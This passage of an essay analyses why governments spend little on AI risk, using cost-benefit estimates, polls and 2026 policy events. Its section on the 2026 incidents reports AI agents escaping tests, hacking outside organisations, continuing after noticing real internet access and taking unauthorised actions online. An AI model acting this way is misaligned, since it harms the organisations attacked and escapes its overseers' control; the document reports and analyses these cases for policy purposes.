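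An earlier arrival of human-level AI, however, would raise the estimated risk. Ord reached 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that it would lead to catastrophe. He published this in 2020, and the tournament took place before ChatGPT's release. If the 50% now applies to the next decade, the same reasoning gives a 10% risk in that decade, about ten times the figure in Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

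### What money can achieve

The effect of spending on AI risk is far more uncertain than the size of the risk. Jones's baseline implies that the first dollars spent save lives at about $25 million each, and Shulman and Thornley's programme saves them at $2.2 million each before discounting. Jones chose a round number for the effect of spending and tried others around it, and Shulman and Thornley appeal to their readers' judgment, so neither figure comes from evidence about AI research.

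Money for AI safety can pay for research on alignment (methods for making AI systems do what people intend), tests before release, or better security against model theft. Tests improve safety only if developers or officials act on bad results. PBS News reports that officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If an administration that wants rapid progress could soften an unwelcome finding, a larger budget would do less to improve safety.

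Spending on safety could also make the danger worse, because methods for controlling AI systems make the systems more useful, which may attract more investment and speed up development. Lee replies that developers already spend at least $200 billion a year on making AI more capable, while worldwide spending on safety was between $0.1 billion and $0.2 billion in 2023. An extra $1 billion for each would multiply safety spending several times over but raise capability spending by at most half a percent. This is a good reply if progress depends on the amount of money in each field, but it is weaker if one discovery in safety research lets companies sell systems they would otherwise have held back.

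Officials also cannot spend a large sum well at short notice. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computers, Jones's $34 billion would employ 34,000 researchers, while the world's 2023 safety budget would have employed 100 to 200. If the field doubled every year from $0.2 billion, it would need more than seven years to reach $34 billion, and most of Jones's decade would be over. Obernolte's committee faced the same problem on a small scale. He proposed removing a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew that amendment too, because nobody knew the right number.

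### Using the VSL for large risks

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from risks of death of around 1 in 10,000. Jones multiplies it by a 1% risk, a hundred times as large, and finds that people would pay $100,000 each to avoid it. That is more than annual US GDP per person, so most people could not pay it at once.

Under Jones's welfare formula, which Martin and Pindyck also use, someone who had to pay within one year would give up about 64% of that year's consumption to remove a 1% risk. Simple multiplication gives 180%. Its error is smaller if people can spread the payment over ten years, when they would give up about 15% of their consumption each year, compared with 18% by simple multiplication.

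Realistic programmes lower the risk by much less than 1 percentage point. People would pay about 15% of one year's consumption to lower it by 0.1 percentage points, while multiplying the VSL by the risk reduction gives 18%. The VSL is therefore a reasonable tool for judging budgets of the size proposed in Congress, but a poor one for a plan to spend a sixth of national output. At that scale, Martin and Pindyck's rule would also apply, so each catastrophe a country prevented would make the next one more expensive to prevent.

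### Regulation in place of spending

A government can also reduce AI risk by making developers pay. A law requiring Anthropic to spend 5% of last year's operating expenses on safety would cost the company at least $600 million, 60 times the American centre's 2026 budget. As with car safety rules, hardly any of the cost would appear in the government's budget.

A small public budget is therefore weaker evidence of neglect in a country with strict rules than in one with weak rules. Regulation also needs public money, because officials who cannot test a model have to trust what its developer tells them. A larger government testing centre and a stricter law would each make the other more useful.

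A strict rule that delays a dangerous model by a year may also delay a medicine that the model would have helped to discover, a loss that is harder to see. Shulman and Thornley accept that very cautious regulation could deprive people now alive of cures and consumer goods, which is one reason they prefer a policy based on cost-benefit analysis. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, which would slow development slightly and also pay for protection.

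### The belief-consistency argument

Lee's open letter to policymakers makes a simpler case for spending more on AI alignment. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its armed forces and about $0.1 billion on AI alignment, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. Lee argues that a government with these budgets must believe that war is 8,000 times as dangerous as AI. On Lee's assumption about the military risk, the government would have to put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.001%. Since experts, superforecasters and the public all put it at 2% or more, Lee demands that the government make the two budgets consistent.

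The strong part of the argument concerns beliefs. If officials accept a 0.05% chance that further study would convince them the risk is at least 2%, they should already believe that the risk is at least 0.001% (0.05% × 2%). Nobody can reasonably be sure that the risk is much lower while admitting that most experts might be right.

The step from beliefs to budgets fails without another assumption. The government in the earlier example spent only twice as much on roads as on chemical plants, although the roads would have killed 20 times as many people, and it could not save one more life by moving money. To avert the most deaths, a government should divide its money between two threats like this:

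AI budget ÷ military budget = (AI risk × e for AI) ÷ (military risk × e for the military)

Here e is the percentage by which a risk falls when its budget rises by 1%, the same quantity as Jones's effectiveness. The budgets should be proportional to the risks only if e is the same for both. Lee states this condition in a footnote and calls it a very reasonable assumption.

Lee illustrates the assumption by supposing that 10% more money might lower a risk by 10%. At current budgets, 10% more for AI risk is $10 million a year, or $780 million over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. If that lowered a 5% risk to 4.5%, and the catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans, it would save an expected 170,000 lives for about $4,600 each, which is less per life than giving out malaria nets. Such a surprising result could be true, but it needs evidence about what the extra $10 million a year would buy.

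Lee replies that uncertainty about the effect is no reason to assume it is zero. If there is a 50% chance that money works as well against AI risk as against military risk, its expected effect is half as large, so for equal risks the AI budget should be half the military budget. Even a 1% chance would justify a military-to-AI spending ratio of only about 100 to 1, far below 8,000 to 1. This is the best argument in the letter, and it would be convincing if anyone knew how well money works against military risk. But nobody can measure how much another $1 billion in military spending lowers the chance of war, and it might raise it.

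A large increase in spending can also be worthwhile when e is low. If a town's whole fire service is one bucket, making the bucket 10% larger does almost nothing, but buying a fire engine may save many lives. Similarly, in Jones's formula, e is close to zero when spending is close to zero, however much each dollar achieves. So when a budget is very small, it is more useful to estimate what a large increase would do.

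One reader of the letter wrote that the military knows how to turn money into protection, and asked what Lee would buy. Lee answered that an army whose tanks were helpless against swarms of drones would keep looking for a defence, even if every known one had failed. Another reader replied that only concrete plans get funded. Lee then suggested better security at AI companies, research grants for universities, and a reserve fund to compensate people and businesses if governments ever had to shut down AI systems in an emergency. The drone example is a good argument for funding research when no solution is known, but an official could not use it to choose between spending $100 million and $100 billion.

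A fairer comparison uses expected deaths. If AI has a 2.1% chance of killing a tenth of Americans by 2100, that is an average of about 9,300 expected deaths a year. With the AI experts' estimate of 12%, the average is about 52,000.

| Threat | Expected American deaths a year | Yearly public spending | Spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | About 90 | $75 billion, the increase in security spending by 2009 | $830 million |
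| Pandemics | About 14,000 | $3.2 billion, for vaccines and other emergency supplies | $230,000 |
| AI, according to superforecasters | About 9,300 | $10 million | $1,100 |
| AI, according to AI experts | About 52,000 | $10 million | $190 |

The gap between pandemics and AI is about 200-fold even with the lower estimate. This is a good reason to look for cheap measures against AI risk that governments have not funded, but it doesn't show that any exist. The table leaves out company spending, and the terrorism figure is what remains after decades of protection, while the AI figures are forecasts.

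### Evidence that would justify moving money

To justify a larger budget, supporters need to estimate what the additional money would do. The White House's request would add about $18 million to the $10 million that Congress provided. If averting one death is valued at $14.1 million, the increase would have to avert about 1.3 expected deaths a year to cover its cost.

Suppose that AI-assisted terrorists have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million Americans, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that half of this risk comes from models the centre can test. If the extra money lets its staff find, in 10% of cases, a dangerous ability that the developer missed, and the developer fixes half of those, the increase would remove 2.5% of the risk.

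0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 lives a year, at about $720,000 each

The money is still well spent if the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000, which works out to $7.2 million per life saved, but not if the chance is 1 in 100,000, which raises the cost to $72 million per life.

Officials can measure most of the numbers in the cost-benefit analysis, but not the chance of the attack. Researchers could secretly train a dangerous ability into a model and see whether the centre's staff find it. The centre could publish how often developers change a model after a bad result. If Britain's larger institute finds dangers that the American centre misses in the same models, extra money probably buys better testing.

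Supporters also need to say where the money should come from, which they can do without settling whether AI is more dangerous than war. Air marshals cost about $180 million per life saved, so taking $18 million a year from them would lead to about one more expected death every ten years. The centre would have to save more lives than that with the same money, and in the example above it would, even if the chance of an attack were 1 in 100,000.

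## What these causes predict for public spending on AI risk

Explanations of risk budgets came from research on older hazards such as floods and nuclear power, so it is not surprising that they fit those hazards. AI is a fairer test because governments began to budget for it only in 2023. Each explanation makes predictions about how much governments spend on AI risk, what they buy first and when they buy it, and some of these predictions have already failed.

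### Why spending should be low

Until the summer of 2026, few people had heard of an AI system doing serious harm by itself. The availability heuristic therefore predicts a small budget, and the American testing centre's budget is small. It also predicts that voters would not be worried, but they were. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that in February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought it was advancing too quickly in May. Some of this worry was probably about jobs rather than deaths, but public indifference cannot explain the low budget.

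If governments free ride, small countries should spend the least. But Britain, with less than 1% of the world's people, is spending about twenty times as much per person on its testing institute as the United States spends on its centre, if the new British money lasts four years. The size of the threat may explain why. At the value Britain uses for road deaths, the institute's extra £120 million would be worth its cost if it averted about 50 British deaths, or about 6,000 deaths worldwide if the danger falls evenly on everyone. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by about 1 in a million would avert that many deaths on average, so a government that cared only about its own citizens could still justify the money.

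Britain also expects to gain in ways that other countries don't. HM Treasury argues that protection against cyber, biological and AI threats gives investors the confidence to build in Britain.

Olson's theory of lobbying predicts that governments will buy protection that AI companies can sell, but hesitate to impose protection that the companies would have to pay for. The British package includes £25 million for British AI and cybersecurity companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026. Later that month, AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Yet 86% of Americans want companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).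 Olson would have expected this kind of policy to struggle despite its popularity, because the companies would have to pay for it.

However, the industry did not act as one lobby. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so. Apart from any lobbying, some senators feared that slowing AI would give China the lead, which gave them a reason to oppose limits. The vote is therefore consistent with Olson's theory but is only weak evidence for it.

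Officials who have to show results can be expected to avoid programmes whose effect nobody can measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, warns that existing tests often fail to capture how AI systems will perform in hostile or high-stakes conditions. By contrast, software flaws are easy to count. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AI tools had found 500 unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. About a week later, the government announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for more. But the testing institute received £120 million, so the difficulty of measuring its effect did not prevent it from being funded.

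### Hostile people before runaway machines

Governments spend more on defence when they face a visible enemy. If the same is true of AI, they will probably pay for protection against people who misuse it before they pay for protection against AI systems that escape human control. They will probably focus especially on misuse for cyberattacks and spreading disease, which are already familiar threats.

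The British package fits this prediction. Of its £415 million for security, 29% is for the AI Security Institute, and the rest is for biological threats and cyber defence. Because the institute also studies misuse, the share for loss of control must be smaller than 29%. In its announcement, HM Treasury promised to protect the country from "hostile threats", and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, spoke of people "who seek to use AI to do us harm".

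This was a fairly demanding test, because the most alarming AI news of the summer was about agents that hacked other organisations without any criminal or foreign government directing them. A government that reacted only to the news would have put more of its money into controlling AI agents.

An unbiased official could reasonably choose the same order. Better disease monitoring also helps against natural outbreaks, and governments know much more about how to monitor sewage for viruses than about how to control a machine more capable than its makers. Americans also worry more about misuse. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

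The same reasoning predicts that security agencies will get money and authority before civilian ones, but the record is mixed. Britain set up its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among its partners. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* also lists the AI Safety Institute, an existing civilian body, as a partner. The American centre also began in a civilian department, Commerce.

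Security has since become more prominent. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), as well as Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

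Fortune's account mentions no budget. The group's members already have government jobs, so they can meet and coordinate at very little cost. The group's first stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and its second is to protect Americans' interests. Until the group has its own money for safety work, it is evidence about who has authority over AI, not about spending on AI risk.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

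In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had hacked outside organisations. None of the three organisations had noticed.

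Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests, the models did have access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Older models continued even after finding evidence that they had reached the real internet, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

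The hacks killed nobody, but they gave officials and journalists something concrete to talk about. If incidents drive spending, budgets should have started to rise afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Incident or warning | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI agents hack a German website, which remains secret until September | None |
| June | None made public | House committee votes to authorise $20 million a year for a federal AI security centre; Trump signs an order on AI innovation and security |
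| Around 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face hack | By 23 July, a House bill to let the government shut down risky models |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three hacks | No new money |
| Early August | A British government evaluation finds that AI agents took unauthorised actions online | No new money |
| Early September | News of the German hack; an Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning | Senators of both parties negotiate a safety bill |
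| Late September | More disclosures of AI agents breaching outside systems | Voluntary accord on 29 September; Senate hearing on 30 September |
| October | Software flaws take European government websites offline | Super Intelligence Force on 4 October; British package on 24 October, with £415 million for security |
| Early December | None new | House Democrats plan investigations and new rules |

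House members unveiled an AI "kill switch" bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), but more than four months after the disclosure, Congress had not provided any extra money for the testing centre. The proposals for a larger centre came before the hacks became public, in a House committee vote in June and the White House's 2027 budget.

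The delay may be normal for Congress, which took months to fund the response to Zika in 2016, and the 2027 budget is still unsettled. But Congress can act much faster when a disaster is bad enough, as when it approved $40 billion three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most likely, incidents without deaths change what politicians discuss and propose, but not what they fund.

Britain announced the funding about three months after the first disclosure. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, which had put pressure on governments to act. Stan links the cyber money to flaws known as PHP2Shell, which had forced government websites across Europe offline in the week before the announcement. The largest security item, biological defence, matches neither event, and the chancellor was due to present a Budget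 on 28 October anyway. The incidents may have made the package larger, but they can't explain most of its contents.

The £120 million for the testing institute is the spending most likely to have been a response to the incidents. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that in August a British evaluation found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online. Ministers therefore had a public example of the institute's usefulness when they decided its budget.

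The German case shows that AI incidents can be easier to hide than accidents involving older hazards. OpenAI's agents hacked the website in May and turned it into a message board for themselves. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) recounts that executives knew about it for weeks before Reuters reported it on 4 September. The Senate was in recess at the time. An airline cannot keep a crash quiet for months, but an AI company may be the only one that knows its agents have misbehaved. Public alarm about AI therefore depends on what companies disclose and when, so a country that requires them to report incidents should adjust its budget sooner.

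A researcher's resignation seems to have moved some senators more than the hacks did. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic. A person giving up a job on principle is easier to picture than software reaching the wrong network. But Coxon resigned after the hacks, and the resignation may have persuaded senators partly because of them.

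### Polls before and after the incidents

Availability also predicts that the incidents made the public more afraid. Polls from before and after them provide a check. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question about AI in daily life for several years, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

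| Poll | Pollster | View | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| May 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| June 2026 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
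| October 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The share of people who think AI is moving too fast was no higher in October than in the spring. The three polls worded the question differently, which could hide a small change, but Quinnipiac repeated another question in March and September. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Either few people followed the news about the hacks, or the news only confirmed what worried people already thought. These questions don't measure how much the issue matters to people when they vote, which could have changed a lot.

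Republicans' and Democrats' views on AI may have diverged. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans agreed. Between the polls, Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". This fits Kahan and colleagues' view that people accept or reject a warning according to their values and loyalties. Some of the difference may be because another pollster ran the October poll.

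The public mostly wants AI to be controlled. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important to set guardrails for AI, and in the October poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most voters think the Trump administration and Congress are not taking the risks seriously enough and want new regulations, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In a September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

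None of these questions asked people what they would pay in taxes. People who dread a hazard are often more willing to demand rules than to pay for protection. American opinion on AI looks similar, so it gives politicians a much stronger reason to pass rules than to expand a testing centre. Politicians also have little to gain from promising more than their rivals, since few Americans think either party is better at handling AI.

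### What one disaster could change

The theories that predict low spending today also predict very high spending after a disaster. AI would probably rank close to nuclear reactor accidents in Slovic's surveys, high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Most Americans fear for human survival, and 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

People can also already picture an AI disaster. Asked about AI, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate people, and said "People relate to that". Similarly, *The China Syndrome* gave Americans a picture of a nuclear accident before the one at Three Mile Island.

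Government spending after a disaster probably depends on whom people blame. If terrorists used AI to spread a disease, governments would probably give large sums to security agencies, as happened after the attacks of 2001. If a company's own AI system caused deaths, regulators would probably change the rules and the industry would pay, as happened after Three Mile Island.

The response to the hacks has followed the second pattern so far. At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety checks. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, a potentially large cost that will not appear in a public budget.

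Rushed measures often target the wrong part of the problem. The House bill of July would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. That power could be valuable if a model were causing harm and officials knew about it. It would not have prevented Anthropic's three hacks, because nobody noticed them until the company later found them in its records. Checking that a test computer has no internet connection would have prevented them at very little cost.

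Suppose that terrorists use a chatbot to help make a poison, and Congress responds by creating a $5 billion-a-year agency to read people's conversations with chatbots. At $14.1 million per statistical life, the agency would have to avert about 355 deaths a year for its benefits to match its cost. A $50 million programme to check the buyers of dangerous chemicals would have to avert about four. Voters who had just seen the attack would notice the agency but probably not the programme, and no politician would want to explain to them why the government wasn't reading the messages.

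The reaction to an AI disaster could be smaller than the reaction against nuclear power. Utilities could burn coal instead of building reactors, but a government that restricts AI may fear falling behind a rival. Trump gives competition with China as his reason for opposing a slowdown. People who benefit from a technology also tend to judge it less dangerous, and 34% of Americans expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. So a disaster could instead lead to more spending on AI itself, which officials would present as defence.

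Governments can reduce the risk of overreacting by making decisions in advance. The Federation of American Scientists suggests tracking a few warning signs, such as how long AI systems can work without help, and tying each one to a decision. Officials who had already compared the options would have a better chance of defending a cheaper one in the week after an attack.

### AI beside defence, pandemics and asteroids

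Misuse and loss of control differ so much in who or what causes the harm that they need separate columns.

| Cause | Defence | Pandemics | Asteroids | Misuse of AI | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Rival states | None, unless someone attacks with a disease | None | Terrorists, criminals and hostile states | None, except perhaps the AI itself |
| Remembered disaster | Past wars | Covid-19 | None, though a comet hit Jupiter in 1994 | Ordinary cyberattacks, but no mass deaths | Hacks during tests, with no deaths |
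| Domestic constituency | Contractors, bases and the towns around them | Vaccine and drug companies | Scientists and telescope builders | Security companies | Researchers, while the industry would pay for strict rules |
| Measurable results | Weapons, but not wars prevented | Speed of vaccines, but not outbreaks prevented | Share of large asteroids found | Software flaws found, but not attacks prevented | Test results, which may not predict real behaviour |
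| Shared benefit | Mostly for the country and its allies | Worldwide | Worldwide | Partly national | Worldwide |

Defence has almost every advantage in the table, loss of control has almost none, and misuse falls in between, as it does in the British package. Based on these five causes alone, spending on loss of control should stay the lowest of the five areas.

Asteroids don't fit the pattern, because they lack most of these advantages and yet the United States is spending about 30 times as much on them as on its AI testing centre. Their one clear advantage is that astronomers can measure progress. Congress could tell NASA to find 90% of the asteroids above a certain size, and anyone can check how close NASA is to that target.

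No government has an equally good target for AI risk. Congress could require the centre to test 90% of the most capable models before release, but this would measure the amount of testing, not the gain in safety. Testing a model also gives much weaker reassurance than calculating an asteroid's orbit, because the model may behave differently outside the test. Better tests could therefore help attract money and make it more useful.

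The comparison has only five columns, and the threats differ in several ways at once, so it cannot show which cause matters most. Pandemic spending suggests that a government may pay to reduce a risk even when other countries share the benefit. Congress pays for vaccines and other emergency supplies that also help foreigners, probably because Americans remember Covid-19 and some companies sell the supplies.

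### Other explanations for low spending

Governments may spend little on AI risk because officials think the risk is small. According to the Federation of American Scientists, policymakers disagree about what kind of technology AI is. Some think it is mostly hype, some treat it as a powerful but normal technology that will spread over decades, and some expect systems far more capable than people. Officials who think AI is mostly hype have no reason to fund research on losing control of it, even if they have no psychological bias. Trump's "hoax" remark fits this explanation. A few weeks later he signed a safety accord and set up a task force, but Fortune's report on the task force mentioned no money. Either his beliefs did not change with his tone, or something other than belief is holding the budget down.

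Governments may also expect the companies to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing to Britain's new biosecurity lab, and Hawley wants developers to be liable for the damage they cause. A good reason to make companies pay for accidents is that it encourages them to prevent them, but this argument is weakest for the largest disasters. At the health department's value per life, a million deaths amount to a loss of $14.1 trillion, nearly half of a year's American output. No company could pay that, and because a company can't lose more than it owns, it has too little reason to guard against anything worse than bankruptcy.

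Governments may also believe that rules work better than money. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) describes Democrats' plans to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that agencies aren't enforcing existing laws. This explanation fits the European Union, which has a binding law, better than the United States, where Congress had neither passed the September safety bills nor funded a large testing centre.

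Finally, US spending may be low because the threat is new. Congress set NASA a target for finding smaller asteroids in 2005, and the telescope meant to find them has still not launched. By that standard, $10 million for AI risk after three years is not unusual. Obernolte's difficulty in naming the right budget for the centre also suggests that Congress is still learning what to fund. But a new threat cannot explain why Britain, which faced the same one, moved so much faster.

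### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation for low spending | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No remembered disaster | Budgets jump after a deadly incident, then shrink | Budgets grow steadily without one |
| Waiting for other countries | Spending rises after an agreement to share the cost | Small countries keep spending more per person than large ones |
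| Industry influence | Binding rules pass only when the largest companies accept them | Congress passes costly rules that the companies oppose |
| No measurable effect | Budgets grow once tests reliably predict real behaviour | Better tests make no difference to budgets |
| Officials think the risk is small | Budgets rise when official estimates of the risk rise | Officials call the risk large and still fund little |
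| Companies should pay | Congress passes liability laws or fees for safety work | Congress imposes no costs on companies and budgets stay low |
| Rules work better than money | New rules come with enough inspectors to enforce them | Governments neither pass rules nor pay for testing |

The American budget for 2027 will provide the earliest evidence. If Congress gives the centre about $28 million, it will only have matched what the White House requested before the hacks became public. A much larger sum would suggest that the incidents did increase spending, or that the Democrats who plan new rules also want to pay for enforcing them.

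Britain will be a better test of panic and neglect. The theory predicts that if a year or two passes without another serious incident, the institute's budget will fall when the £120 million runs out. But it will be hard to tell neglect from a sensible cut unless the institute has published how many dangers it found and what the developers did about them.

Comparing how governments respond to the same incident could also separate some of the explanations. Every government hears about an AI hack on the same day, but governments differ in their laws, their AI industries and their opinions of the risk. If countries with large AI companies consistently regulate less in response than countries without them, industry influence becomes a more plausible explanation. Such countries may also lose more from slowing AI down, so researchers would need to compare countries whose economies depend on AI to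 a similar extent.

The cheapest useful evidence would be a confidential survey asking the officials who write the budgets how likely they think it is that AI will kill a million people in the next decade, and how much a further $100 million would lower that chance. If most put the chance at one in a billion, that alone would explain a small budget. If most put it at one in a hundred and thought the money would help, politics would explain the low spending, rather than their judgment of the risk.
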